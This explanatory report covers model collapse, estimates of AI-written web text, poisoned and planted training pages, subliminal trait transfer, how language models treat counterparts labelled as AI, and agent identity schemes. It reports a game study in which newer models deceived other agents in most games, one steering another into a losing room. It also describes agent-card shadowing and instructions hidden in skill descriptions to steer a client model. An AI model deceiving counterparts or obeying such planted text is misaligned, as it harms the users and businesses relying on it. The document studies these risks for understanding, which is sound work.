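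In *Position: Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) found eight definitions of collapse in 28 papers. In one experiment, an image generator's error doubled by the fifth round and then levelled off. The experimenters called this collapse, while Gerstgrasser and colleagues read the same graph as evidence that keeping earlier data prevents collapse. Schaeffer and colleagues argue that the most alarming predictions depend on unrealistic conditions, above all the deletion of earlier data, but that the threat to rare cases is real. Schaeffer also co-wrote the Gerstgrasser study, so he isn't neutral, but he seems right that deleting earlier data is unrealistic.

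Recent work has concentrated on rare cases. *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration* (2026) tries to forecast the probability that a model's coverage of a rare group will fall below a chosen fraction within a fixed number of rounds. Unlike the recipe example, it allows coverage to recover between rounds. *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* (2026) repeats the argument that languages with little available text may suffer earlier and more severely because they are rare in a web crawl.

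### Synthetic text that developers choose

Developers also generate training text on purpose. In the Meta-led study *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025) trained more than 1,000 models on different mixtures of web text and AI text. Some of the AI text was web pages that a language model had rewritten in clearer English or as questions and answers. With larger amounts of data, models trained on one third rewritten pages and two thirds ordinary web text reached the same loss 5–10 times faster than models trained on web text alone.

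Training on rewritten pages alone was no faster than training on ordinary web text. The study also had a model write textbook chapters from keywords, and training on these alone gave notably worse results. After about 20 billion tokens, a model with a billion parameters did better on a mixture containing one third textbooks than on pure web text, but a mixture containing two thirds textbooks remained worse than pure web text. A rewritten page keeps much of what a person wrote, which may be why it does less harm than a chapter that a model invented.

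The results cover only one round of training on AI text, so they can't show what many rounds would do. The web text was also unfiltered, and part of the benefit may come from tidying up messy pages.

Developers can check synthetic text as well as select it. In *Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning* (2026), a pipeline writes many candidate instructions in each round, keeps a limited number and has a strong labeller supply verified answers. Each new model starts from the same base model and trains on all the verified examples so far, so earlier rounds can affect it only through the data.

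A developer that works this way knows which text is synthetic and can discard it if the results are poor. *SynthSentry* (2026) points out that the published remedies for collapse assume the developer controls the training loop, knows which model generated the text, or has labels. A developer using an unmarked web page has none of these advantages.

### How much of the web is AI-made

Every estimate of AI's share of web text depends on a detector that makes mistakes in both directions. If p is the true share of AI pages, s the share of them that the detector catches and e the share of human pages that it wrongly flags, the flagged share is:

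```
f = p·s + (1 − p)·e
```

If a detector correctly flags 72% of AI-made pages (s) and wrongly flags 4.5% of human-written pages (e), it would flag 27% of the pages in a sample where one in three is AI-made, and 4.5% in a sample with no AI-made pages at all.

Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, made the most thorough attempt to correct for these errors. They analysed 5.1 million pages from 71 snapshots of Common Crawl, taken between January 2019 and August 2026. They treated flags on pages from before 2022 as false alarms, because language models had written hardly any web text by then. They used collections of known AI text to estimate how much the detectors missed.

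An estimated 24% of the pages in the August 2026 snapshot contained text that an AI had written or edited. That share has grown by about 8 percentage points a year since January 2025. It was 33% for pages only in English and 17% for pages with no English. The share was 29.5% on .com sites but about 6% on .edu and .gov sites. Small, rarely linked sites, such as those of a Swedish rabbit breeder and a German hair salon, are in the groups with the most AI text.

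The estimate is least reliable for pages not in English. The main detector, Open Pangram, caught about 72% of fully AI-written English text in an independent test but only 36% in other languages, and most of the non-English pages were in languages for which the team had no test data.

*How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026), a Pew Research Center study, used the same archive and detector but found a far lower share, with signs of AI authorship on 10% of 10,000 English-language pages from July 2026. This count isn't corrected for detector errors, but that can't explain much of the difference. If the detector wrongly flagged 1% of human pages, a true share of 33% would produce Pew's result only if the detector also missed about 70% of the AI pages.

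The two teams probably set the detector differently, since it flagged about 1% of Pew's pages from before ChatGPT but 4.5% of the older English pages in the study by Visokay and colleagues. That study also left out pages with under 500 characters of main text, a step Pew doesn't describe. Its margin of error for English pages, 32.2–33.4%, therefore makes the result look much more certain than it is.

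These are shares of everything in the archive, old pages included. Recently published pages contain more AI text:

- Pew found signs of AI on 35% of the pages dated after ChatGPT's release. According to Pew Research Center, only 10–15% of pages carry a date, and these are not a random selection.
- A study by Imperial College London, the Internet Archive and Stanford put the share at about 35% of newly published English-language websites by mid-2025, as reported in The Decoder's *Researchers find AI text is making the internet more uniform*. It used a version of the Pangram detector too, so the agreement with Pew is weaker support than it looks.
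- The marketing firm Graphite counted about half of new English articles and listicles as mainly AI-generated, according to Axios' *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* (2026). This share has been roughly flat since early 2025. It excludes other kinds of page, such as product listings.

None of these estimates comes close to Europol's 2022 forecast. The EU's police agency expected AI to generate 90% of online content by 2026, according to Axios' *AI writing hasn't overwhelmed the web yet* (2025).

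The choice of detector can change the result even on the same pages. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) ran GPTZero on 500 articles that Pangram had classified as AI and 500 that it had classified as human. The detectors labeled 118 articles differently. The AI share was 40% with GPTZero and 50% with Pangram, because nearly all the disagreements were over articles that only Pangram had flagged.

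### Copied errors, planted pages and hidden traits

Keeping old human text protects variety but does little about false statements. Suppose a chatbot generates a false date for a minor battle and 20 websites publish it. A later model's training data may then contain the false date 20 times and the right one twice, even though the correct pages are still there. In a similar result, Shumailov and colleagues found that later models produced text that the original model would never have written.

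Detecting AI text only partly solves this problem, because knowing whether an AI wrote a page doesn't establish whether the page is correct. Schaeffer and colleagues suggest that search companies could suffer most if their models learn invented facts.

People also plant machine-made text deliberately. The tool Nepenthes sends crawlers into a maze of meaningless pages. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) looked for such pages in FineWeb, a public collection of training text filtered from Common Crawl. Two crawls from 2025 had captured 36 pages from one maze, and the study found one of them among the more than 443 million FineWeb documents from those crawls. The page contained nonsense about the Red Sox and the population of Las Vegas, and FineWeb's language filter classified it as English with 98.5% confidence.

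FineWeb's filters evidently removed most of this maze, and one page of nonsense in 443 million documents can hardly damage a model. But these pages were easy to filter out because a simple word-frequency program generated them. Someone who wanted to plant a false claim could use a language model to write fluent pages that look like ordinary articles, and a filter that scores quality by style would be unlikely to remove them.

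AI text may also transmit traits that no reader could find in it. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025, published in Nature in 2026), Cloud, Le and colleagues gave a "teacher" model a preference for owls and had it write sequences of numbers. A "student" model trained on these numbers came to prefer owls too. Harmful tendencies could spread in the same way.

According to Nature Asia, the teacher and student were versions of the same model, such as GPT-4.1, and the traits in the study were simple. This limits the danger from ordinary web pages, which come from many models and from people.

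Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that the effect is fragile. LoRA is a form of fine-tuning that saves compute by training a small add-on and leaving the model's own weights unchanged. In one test on Qwen, an open model, the student mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers about favourite animals before training and in 50.4% afterwards. When the researchers removed the standard opening instruction used during training, the figure fell to 12.9%. The effect disappeared when they trained all of the model's weights.

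Companies normally train all the weights when they build a model from web text, so this is fairly good evidence that accidental transfer through a web crawl is unlikely. The evidence is less reassuring about GPT-4.1, because OpenAI doesn't publish how its fine-tuning service works and Nief and colleagues could study only open models. The risk seems greatest when a company trains a model on text from an earlier version, and in that case the company knows where the text came from.

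### What a filter could remove

The following figures are hypothetical. Suppose 40 of every 100 pages in a crawl are AI-made, and the developer wants to remove them. The example assumes that marks never appear on human text, so only the detectors remove human pages by mistake.

| Filter | AI pages left | Human pages left | AI share |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40 | 60 | 40% |
| Detector that catches 70% and wrongly drops 5% of human text | 12 | 57 | 17% |
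| Detector that catches 95% and wrongly drops 5% of human text | 2 | 57 | 3% |
| Marks: half of generators use them, 90% are readable | 22 | 60 | 27% |
| Marks: half of generators use them, 10% are readable | 38 | 60 | 39% |
| Marks: all generators use them, 90% are readable | 4 | 60 | 6% |
| Marks (half, 90% readable), then the 70% detector | 6.6 | 57 | 10% |

The 70% detector is close to what Open Pangram achieved on English pages in Visokay and colleagues' study. It removes more AI text than marks do when only half of generators use them, even if 90% of those marks are readable. The 90% figure is very optimistic for a crawler today, since reading a text watermark requires a secret key and editing damages the watermark. An outside crawler could probably manage something nearer to the 10% row, where marks make almost no difference. Marks help more when they are checked before running a detector,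 which then has fewer AI pages to find.

The detectors in the table also discard human writing, which a filter that relies on well-designed marks rarely does. In a crawl of ten billion pages, either detector would drop 300 million human-written pages, and not at random. In Visokay and colleagues' study, Open Pangram flagged 28.5% of bilingual pages from before 2022, although people must have written nearly all of them, and its false alarms tended to cluster on particular sites. A developer that used it to protect variety could remove a large part of the web's bilingual writing.

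It is also unclear how low the AI share needs to be. Shumailov and colleagues found only minor damage when they kept 10% of the original data, and even the unfiltered crawl is 60% human. If the concern is variety in general, an AI share of 17% may be tolerable. Dohmatob and colleagues' result suggests that even a 3% share could limit the benefit of more data, though nobody has shown this for a large language model trained on the web. The percentage is a poor guide to the risk from planted falsehoods, which depends on how many pages repeat the same claim.

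### What developers do in practice

AI companies publish little about how they handle AI text from the web. Anthropic, for example, has said it trained Claude 4 on public web pages, text it generated itself, and data from third parties, contractors and consenting users. It listed deduplication and classification among its filtering methods but didn't say whether the classifiers look for AI writing. Public collections such as FineWeb filter by language, quality and repetition, which removes a lot of spam but isn't designed to separate human writing from AI writing.

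Developers can also train on old pages. Common Crawl has kept dated copies of the web since 2008, so a developer can be fairly sure that a page captured before 2022 has a human author. Shumailov and colleagues expected this to favour companies that had collected their data early, though latecomers can get much of the same material from the public archive. But old pages contain nothing about recent events, new software or current law, so developers still need recent text, where AI's share is highest.

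Developers also buy text from publishers, as OpenAI does through its licences with Condé Nast and others. A licence identifies the source of the text but doesn't guarantee a human author. The newspaper study found signs of AI in roughly 9% of 186,000 American articles from summer 2025, mostly at small local papers. The buyer can at least ask the publisher which text is AI-generated, and a contract could require the publisher to label it.

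A developer could also favour .edu, .gov and widely linked sites, which contain much less AI text. This would be cheap and require no detector, but it would remove many small personal and local sites, including the Swedish rabbit breeder's, which might contain knowledge that hardly anyone else has written down.

No large AI company is publicly known to filter its training data by watermarks, C2PA records or AI-disclosure labels. AI companies mostly can't read one another's text watermarks, but Google, Anthropic and OpenAI could each search a web crawl for their own without another company's help. Each would find only some of the AI text, but it would be text from its own earlier models, which the subliminal learning experiments give the most reason to be cautious about.

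## How AI models behave when told that a counterpart or author is an AI

Even a signal that perfectly identified other AIs would help only if the agent receiving it used that information sensibly. Researchers usually study how models respond to such information by stating in the prompt that a counterpart or author is an AI, then comparing the model's behaviour with and without the statement. The models could not check this statement, and in some experiments it was false.

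### A game against oneself

In *The AI in the Mirror* (Long and Teplica, 2025), two models play 20 rounds of a public goods game. In each round, each model receives 10 points, gives between 0 and 10 of them to a shared pot and keeps the rest. The game then multiplies the pot by 1.6 and splits it equally.

If one player gives 8 points and the other gives 2, the pot grows from 10 to 16 and each player gets 8 back. The first player ends the round with 2 + 8 = 10 points and the second with 8 + 8 = 16. Each would have earned 16 if both had given everything, and 10 if neither had given anything. Each point given returns only 0.8 to the giver, so a purely selfish player does best in any one round by giving nothing.

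OpenAI's GPT-4o played Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, and Meta's Llama 4 Maverick played Alibaba's Qwen3. The prompt described the opponent either as "another AI agent" or, falsely, by the model's own name, so that GPT-4o read that it was playing GPT-4o. The prompt could also include an instruction to put collective welfare first or to maximise the model's own payoff. The models played 100 games per version under each combination of instructions.

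The table shows how much a model's average contribution changed, in points per round, when it was told it was playing itself. The last two columns come from a second experiment with reworded prompts.

| Model | Both cooperative | Both selfish | Both cooperative, reworded | Both selfish, reworded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | −2.25 | +2.98 | −0.47 | +0.15 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.44 | +3.25 | −0.26 | +0.53 |
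| Llama 4 Maverick | −1.10 | +1.96 | +0.35 | −0.47 |
| Qwen3 | −2.83 | +2.64 | −0.08 | −0.63 |

In the first experiment, models with cooperative instructions became less generous towards a supposed copy of themselves, and models with selfish instructions became more generous. According to one sentence in the paper, all models gave less in both cases, but this is probably a mistake, because the paper's table and conclusion contradict it for the selfish case.

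Every model except Llama 4 already showed a gap of two to three points in the first round. The models had no information about their opponents' moves at that point, so the difference must come from the prompt.

The second experiment reworded the prompts, stopped repeating the rules and the opponent's name before every round, and no longer required the models to explain their reasoning before choosing. Long and Teplica describe the effects as conserved but slightly less pronounced, which seems to understate the change. Across the four models and nine combinations of instructions, 14 of the 36 differences changed direction, and the largest fell from 4.2 points to 1.3. Some of the small differences are probably noise.

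The repeated reminders may explain part of the original effect, because a model that keeps reading that it is playing itself may start to suspect a trick. Claude Sonnet 4 sometimes remarked on the reminders in its reasoning, and in one game it counted up to "the SEVENTH reminder".

In a third experiment, four real copies of one model played together. A cooperative Claude Sonnet 4 gave as much as 2.5 points more when it knew the others were copies, the reverse of its behaviour in the two-player games. GPT-4o showed no significant change. The opponent's name evidently can matter, but these results aren't enough to predict whether a model will give more or less.

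None of the prompts named a human opponent. The comparison is between "an AI" and "you", so it can't show whether models treat AIs differently from people.

### Why a copy might deserve cooperation

A selfish player can have a good reason to cooperate with a copy of itself. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each of two players chooses to cooperate or defect. Defecting pays more whatever the other player does, yet both earn more if both cooperate than if both defect. Suppose that two cooperators earn 3 points each, two defectors earn 1 each, and a lone defector earns 5. If the other player is similar enough to make the same switch to defection with probability b, the expected payoffs are:

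```
Cooperate:  3
Defect:     b·1 + (1 − b)·5 = 5 − 4b
```

Defecting has no advantage once b reaches 0.5. This reasoning is controversial because one player's choice doesn't cause the other's, so critics say a player should ignore the correlation and defect.

In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) told nine models how similar they were to the other player, using a similarity score from 0% to 100%. Six always defected at 0% and always cooperated at 100%, with full cooperation starting between 60% and 80%. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every score. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 70% of the time at a score of 80% but defected again at higher scores. Each figure comes from only ten trials, so the percentages are rough.

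This could explain why selfish models gave more to a supposed copy in Long and Teplica's first experiment, but not why cooperative ones gave less.

Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 responded even to similarity scores that represented random noise. Three models sometimes cooperated after reading only that a score existed but was unavailable. When models read another model's reasoning and judged how similar it was to their own, they systematically rated it as very similar.

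That makes such an agent easy to exploit. In the example above, a defector that persuades its counterpart that they are alike earns 5 points instead of 1. An unsupported claim to be the same model is a declared signal, and here a defector would gain by making it falsely.

### People and AIs as counterparts

*LLMs Position Themselves as More Rational Than Humans* (Kim, 2025) compared human and AI opponents directly. Each of 28 models played a game in which everyone picks a number from 0 to 100, and the player closest to two thirds of the average wins. If the others guess at random, the average is about 50 and the best guess is about 33. If the others have worked that out too, the best guess is about 22, and so on down to 0 if all players reason perfectly. People most often guess between 22 and 33.

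Kim classified 21 of the models as clearly distinguishing between opponents. Their median guess was 20 against humans and 0 against other AIs. Kim interprets this as self-awareness, but it may only reflect accurate information about how people usually play and an assumption that AIs reason further. The experiment can't test that assumption, because the opponents didn't exist. The paper also gives two versions of the label, "other AI models" and "advanced AI models", and the word "advanced" would itself suggest a skilful opponent.

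In a different experiment, *When Agents See Humans as the Outgroup* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents share fairly. It divided 64 agents into two arbitrary groups, a method psychologists have long used with people. An agent split points between two others by choosing one of 13 options, ordered from most favourable to one recipient to most favourable to the other. Agents favoured their own group when both groups consisted of AIs. This favouritism disappeared when the prompt described the other group as entirely human, and agents chose options near the middle.

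The researchers suggest that models learn group favouritism from human writing and also learn a norm of treating people fairly, which the word "human" activates. They didn't test that explanation in this experiment. Even so, the result implies that an agent that correctly announces itself as an AI might get a worse deal than one that passes for a person.

When models receive advice, the adviser's expertise seems to matter more than whether the adviser is human. In *Who Do LLMs Trust?*, Bajaj and Tiganj (2026) asked four models yes-or-no questions after telling them how "friends", "experts" or "other LLMs" (large language models) had answered. On reading-comprehension questions, the models followed nine wrong experts 36.5% of the time and nine wrong AIs 16.0% of the time. They got 10–12% of these questions wrong without any advice, so the AIs' bad advice had only a small effect.

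Nine friends who gave wrong answers had about as little influence on the models as nine AIs that did. In a second test, one person and one AI gave opposite answers. When a model changed its original answer on the reading questions, it moved towards the person in 91% of cases if the person was an expert, but in only 40% if the person was a friend. An adviser labelled "AI" therefore has less influence than an expert, but not less than an ordinary person. The models saw only the advisers' answers, not their arguments or track records.

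Training can also change how a model responds to such labels. In the trust games of *Social Priors* (2026), a model started with $10 and chose how much to send to another player. Models with prosocial training sent more than models with antisocial training when the other player was an unfamiliar person or a user of an AI assistant, but the difference was smaller when the other player was an AI agent. Information about the other player's past behavior also seemed to change the amounts, though it didn't always remove the effect of training.

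### Honesty among newer agents

Most of these models are one or more generations old. *Four Bridges* (Casey, Simeone and colleagues, 2026) tested eight newer models in a game that gives an agent a reason to mislead others. Four agents each choose one of four rooms. Three rooms contain food, worth 2 points to an agent alone in the room, 1 point each to two that share it, and nothing to three or more. An agent that chooses the fourth, the "death room", loses a point. One agent knows which room that is, and nobody instructs it to lie.

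The informed agent behaved deceptively in 73% of games. The rate was 6% for GPT-5.6 Terra, 90% for the most deceptive GPT model, and 100% for Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.6. Casey and colleagues define deception broadly, counting silence as deceptive, which accounts for much of Grok's score. Claude Opus 5 went further and proposed the death room to another agent in 90% of its games.

Deception fell sharply in six of the eight models when the prompt also told all four agents that one of them knew the death room. The statement didn't identify the informed agent, but it gave the others a reason to ask questions and the informed agent a reason to expect them.

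The game had no human players, so the high rates don't show that models are less honest with AIs than with people. They do show that one model's behaviour can be a poor predictor of another's, even when the same company made both. GPT-4o, used in the experiments by Long and Teplica and by Kundu and colleagues, is likewise a poor guide to newer models. In the Prisoner's Dilemma without a similarity score, it chose more or less at random, while the eight newer models defected essentially every time.

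Deployed agents also face conditions that these games leave out. A shopping agent spends a user's money and has instructions about how to spend it, while points in the games have no real value. The games state the opponent's identity as a fact in the prompt. A deployed agent might instead receive it as a claim from the counterpart, which it could doubt, or in a web header that its software never shows to the model.

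The experiments are good evidence that a label can change what a model does, but much weaker evidence of what a particular agent will do. To find out, an operator would have to test its own agent with its own instructions and several wordings of the label.

### Unlabelled text by people and models

In *AI–AI bias*, Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025) tested whether models prefer products, research papers and films when another model has written the description. They collected 109 product descriptions from an online shop, 100 scientific abstracts and 250 film summaries from Wikipedia. Five models, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, then wrote their own versions.

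For each product, GPT-4 reduced the shop's description to a list of features, and each model wrote a new description from that list. A model acting as the buyer's assistant then received the human and AI descriptions and had to recommend one. The prompt did not identify who wrote either description. Each pair appeared in both orders, because many models tend to pick whichever option comes first.

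The researchers also asked 13 research assistants to choose, with six judging each type of text. The table shows how often people and models picked the item with the AI-written description.

| Item | GPT-4's text: people | GPT-4's text: models | GPT-3.5's text: people | GPT-3.5's text: models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product | 36% | 89% | 29% | 66% |
| Paper | 61% | 78% | 49% | 60% |
| Film | 58% | 70% | 57% | 56% |

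The gap is largest for products, where most people preferred the shop's own description. For GPT-3.5's film summaries there was no gap.

In a letter to the journal, *Addressing the broader implications of AI–AI bias in decision-making systems*, Yu (2025) objected that the models were never told who wrote the texts, so they might have been choosing a fluent, regular style or better descriptions. In *Reply to Yu et al*, Kulveit, Laurito and colleagues (2025) answered that professionals often write product descriptions, and that they had measured bias as the gap between models' and people's choices because the AI descriptions might be better. They accepted that the models may have been reacting to style, but still considered this a mistake because well-styled prose is not evidence of a better product.

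The reply answers the argument about quality fairly well, at least for products, where models chose GPT-4's text more than twice as often as people did. But only six people judged each type of text, and a larger group might have chosen differently. Yu's point about identity stands, because the experiment shows that models prefer a way of writing but doesn't show that they favour other AIs as such.

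*A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (Żatuchin, 2026) tested on the same data whether each model favours its own writing, for example whether GPT-4 chooses GPT-4's descriptions more often than other models do. For products, models chose their own text over the human version 78.8% of the time and other models' text 77.5% of the time. Across all three types of text, the advantage for a model's own writing was 1.9 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −0.8 to 4.6, so it could easily be zero. The data would almost certainly have revealed an advantage of 5 points.

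Żatuchin runs a company that measures how AI systems describe brands, and so has a commercial interest in whether those systems share the same preferences. But the result comes from public data that anyone can recheck. It also fits the earlier finding by Choi and colleagues that models are poor at recognising other model families from a single answer, since models can prefer the same style without recognising which model produced it.

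All five models date from 2024 or earlier. Żatuchin cites a newer study of AI search engines, which found that Gemini, GPT and Claude shared 79–84% of their preferences about web content. This suggests that the shared preference persists in later models. If it does, sellers can appeal to most shopping agents by having an AI write their descriptions. Laurito and colleagues worry that people who can't or won't pay for AI writing help would then lose business.

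### What a label does to the same text

Labels seem to have the opposite effect. In *The Human-Authorship Halo*, Haverals and Martin (2026) had GPT-4 write its own versions of 30 passages from an English translation of Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, a 1947 book that retells one small incident on a bus in 99 styles. Then 556 people and 13 AI models chose which of two passages better matched a given style.

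Some judges saw no labels, some saw correct labels, and some saw swapped labels that attributed GPT-4's passage to Queneau. In a second study, 14 models wrote passages and compared one another's passages with Queneau's. The table shows how often the judges chose the AI-written passage.

| Judges | No labels | Correct labels | Swapped labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, first study | 55.3% | 47.8% | 61.5% |
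| Models, first study | 49.4% | 29.8% | 64.1% |
| Models, second study | 54.5% | 39.9% | 65.7% |

In the first study, swapping the labels moved the models' choices by 34.3 percentage points and people's choices by 13.7. Queneau's fame doesn't seem to be the main reason, because the effect was about as large when the labels were just "AI-authored" and "Human-authored", and when one label described the AI as "award-winning".

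One exercise forbids the letter "e", which the human version never uses and GPT-4's version uses nine times. Models chose GPT-4's version in 11 of 38 trials when it was labelled correctly and in 23 of 36 when it was labelled as human-written. People chose it less often under the false label, in 6 of 33 trials compared with 12 of 31. The samples are small, but they suggest that a label can affect a model's judgement even when checking the letters would show which version follows the rule.

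Haverals and Martin suspect that models learn a bias against AI writing from their training text, and that further training on human approval teaches them to defer to people, but the two researchers tested neither cause. The models' explanations for their choices don't help much in identifying the cause, because the models gave them after choosing and often reversed their arguments when the labels changed.

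These results are compatible with Laurito and colleagues' findings, because a model can like the style of AI prose and still rate it lower when told that an AI wrote it. But judging literary style is very different from choosing a product, and people also tend to value human authorship more in creative work. The product experiment had no labels, so it can't show how much an accurate label would lower GPT-4's 89% figure.

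### A reason to remove the label

If AI readers mark down text labeled as AI-written, authors who use AI have a reason to remove the label. In the second study, the AI-written passages gained 14.6 percentage points when the labels were removed and another 11.2 when the labels falsely named a human author. A seller whose customers use shopping agents could expect to do best with an AI-written description that doesn't mention the AI.

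A seller that removed the AI label from its page might gain less than 14.6 points. The experiment always labelled both passages or neither, so a correctly labelled AI passage was disadvantaged by both its own label and the human label on its competitor. On the web, most competing pages would probably have no label.

An author's incentive to delete a mark also depends on whether the reading model can see it. A model can easily read an HTML attribute that marks an article as `ai-generated` if the agent's software passes the attribute on. An outside AI reader can't detect a text watermark, so an author loses nothing by leaving it in. Authors therefore have the most reason to delete the marks that are most useful to other people's agents, and those marks are also the easiest to delete.

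Websites also discourage honest labeling when they refuse agents that identify themselves as AI. Operators of AI readers could make honest labels less of a disadvantage by hiding them from the model when authorship doesn't matter, such as when an agent compares the battery life of two phones. They could still show the model the label on product reviews, where a buyer wants to know whether a person tried the phone.

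## Trust between agents: what a verified identity supports

The models in those experiments had only a researcher's statement of who their counterpart was. Agents that do business with each other can ask for evidence, and several schemes now let them identify themselves. But even good evidence that a counterpart is an AI gives an agent little reason to rely on that counterpart.

### Agent cards

Agent2Agent, or A2A, is a protocol with which one agent hands work to another. Ghumare (2026) reports in *A2A v1.0* that Google released it in April 2025 and that more than 150 organisations support it. An agent that accepts work publishes an agent card, a text file that other programs can read, usually at `/.well-known/agent-card.json` on its operator's website. A shoe shop's card might look like this:

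```
{
  "name": "Shoe Finder",
  "description": "Finds shoes in stock and takes orders",
  "version": "1.0.0",
  "provider": {"organization": "Example Shoes", "url": "https://shop.example"},
  "supportedInterfaces": [{"url": "https://shop.example/a2a",
      "protocolBinding": "HTTP+JSON", "protocolVersion": "1.0"}],
  "capabilities": {"streaming": false},
  "defaultInputModes": ["text/plain"],
  "defaultOutputModes": ["text/plain"],
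  "skills": [{"id": "find", "name": "Find shoes",
      "description": "Searches by size and price", "tags": ["shoes"]}],
  "signatures": [...]
}
```

The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* requires most of these fields, including the skills and the address that receives messages. The provider and the signatures are optional. The card has no field for whether the agent is an AI. An operator can mention it in the description, as one of the specification's examples does, but anyone can write that. An ordinary stock-lookup program could have the same card.

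A signature protects the card against changes, as it does a web request. The signer first puts the card into a standard form, with the fields in alphabetical order and no extra spaces, so that the client (the agent that wants work done) can rebuild exactly the same text. The specification makes signing optional and recommends, but does not require, that clients check at least one signature before trusting a card.

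Ghumare describes an attack called shadowing, in which an attacker copies a trusted card and changes only the address that receives the work. The original signature doesn't match the altered card. But a signature can include a web address for the public key, so the attacker can sign the altered card with a new key and give that key's address. The client is safe only if it already knows which keys belong to the real shop.

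If the card has no signature, the client still knows which website it came from, because the encrypted connection confirms the domain. A valid signature also shows that the holder of a particular key approved the text. Neither check verifies the card's claims about what the agent can do or how well it does it. A dishonest operator can hide instructions for the client's language model in the skill descriptions and sign those. The client also doesn't learn which model the agent runs, which tools it uses or what it plans to do.

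Agent Community's *PKA Endpoint Proof* describes a related check, in which an agent's address proves that it holds the key published for it in DNS. The document states that this doesn't authenticate a user or authorise an action.

Only the agent that accepts work has to publish a card. The agent that sends the work usually shows a credential it obtained beforehand, such as an access key. The accepting agent then knows which account sent the work, but a person or a simple script could be using that account.

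### Approval by a payment network

Visa announced its Trusted Agent Protocol on 14 October 2025, according to PYMNTS's *Visa Introduces ‘Trusted Agent Protocol’ for AI Shopping*. Mastercard's equivalent is Agent Pay. Both use Web Bot Auth signatures, but the agent must first register with the payment network, which lists the agent's public key in a directory. Cloudflare explains that the agent also includes in each signature a one-time value and a tag that shows the shop whether the agent is browsing or paying.

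Mastercard's *Level 1 Agentic Commerce*, a guide for shops, lists what the networks check before they certify an agent. The agent must confirm the customer's identity and get permission to buy, handle payment details securely, record exactly what the customer asked for, and follow privacy rules. A signature from a certified agent is therefore much better evidence of trustworthiness than one from a newly registered domain.

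A verified identity is still evidence of a past review. Visa's *Getting started with Trusted Agent Protocol* claims that checking the signature ensures that the request, "and thus the agent, is authentic, unaltered". The signature supports this claim for the parts of the request it covers, but not for the agent, because an agent that has picked up a malicious instruction from a web page still signs with the same key.

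Mastercard tells shops in its guide that they can trust certified agents, but also that certification "does not replace your existing risk management". The second piece of advice is safer to follow because the checks can easily go wrong, as the guide's own code shows. The instructions are to reject any signature valid for more than eight minutes, but the sample request has one valid for an hour. The sample checking program accepts only Visa's two tags, so a shop that copied it unchanged would turn away agents using Mastercard's.

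Many legitimate agents will never have this approval. The guide warns shops not to treat open-source agents that people run themselves, such as OpenClaw, as malicious just because they aren't registered. It recommends the usual checks for an online card payment instead. Elsewhere, Mastercard promotes the scheme as a way to admit approved agents "while blocking untrusted traffic". A shop that blocked every unregistered agent would lose legitimate customers.

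### Two voice agents and a sound code

A voice call has no place for an agent card, so the booking agent and the restaurant's AI receptionist need another way to recognise each other as AIs. Developers Boris Starkov and Anton Pidkuiko demonstrated one in 2025 at a London hackathon run by the voice-AI company ElevenLabs. ElevenLabs' *What happens when two AI voice assistants have a conversation?* describes how one voice agent tried to book a hotel room for a wedding while another played the hotel. The developers told both agents to switch from speech to a sound code if they believed the other was an AI, but didn't tell them they were talking to one.

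According to HotHardware's *Watch Two AIs Freakishly Talk In Their Own Language*, the caller introduced itself as an AI agent calling on Starkov's behalf. The hotel's agent answered that it was an AI too and suggested "GibberLink mode". The two then switched from speech to bursts of tones that encoded their messages, much as old modems did.

The code the agents used came from ggwave, an existing open-source program. *Gibberlink*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, quotes the condition for using it: the agent had to realise that the other party was an AI, and the other party had to confirm the switch.

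Neither agent proved that it was an AI. Another ElevenLabs page attributes the recognition to timing, phrasing and other signals, but in the accounts of the demonstration, the caller announced that it was an AI. Once the tones began, each agent had evidence that the other side could decode them, but a person with a laptop could also decode them using ggwave's public web version.

This weak evidence was enough for choosing a code, because neither side could gain by lying. A person who falsely claimed to be an AI would have heard only noise. The same evidence would be much weaker support for anything one side could exploit, such as paying a deposit.

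### What EU law requires agents to disclose

Article 50(1) of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design AI systems that interact with people so that those people know they are dealing with AI. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems*, published on 20 July 2026, explain what this means for agents. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

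Under the guidelines, an agent that makes bookings, negotiates or buys things has to tell the people it deals with that it is an AI and for whom it is acting. Its developer often can't know in advance whether it will be dealing with a person. In that case, the agent must disclose both facts wherever contact with a person is reasonably likely. For a booking agent, that probably means every call to a restaurant. An AI receptionist that answers the call will get the same announcement, although the law doesn't require disclosure to an AI.

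The guidelines exclude back-end exchanges between AI systems whose output isn't meant to reach a person. So if a shopping agent checks stock with a shop's agent through A2A, Article 50(1) doesn't require either agent to identify itself as an AI. The same probably applies when an agent clicks through a shop's ordinary pages and only a server responds.

People must also be able to notice the disclosure. Imperceptible metadata and watermarks are insufficient by themselves, as are distinctive tones on a phone call. A header identifying the visitor as an AI therefore wouldn't satisfy Article 50(1), nor would GibberLink's tones without the spoken introductions. The guidelines mention credentials that an agent could use to prove its identity, perhaps stored in the EU's digital identity wallets, but call for verifiable disclosure only "to the extent feasible".

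There is no general duty to signal to machines because the Commission reads Article 50(1) as protecting people, who need to know what they are dealing with before they decide how far to trust it. Article 50(2) does require machine-readable marks on content, but a mark on a product description doesn't identify the agent ordering the product.

Such a signal would nevertheless help an agent follow one passage, which says it should disclose itself to its own user at key steps, including when it relies on another AI's output. To recognise those steps reliably, the agent needs to know when output came from an AI, but Article 50(1) doesn't require the other agent to announce itself in a back-end exchange.

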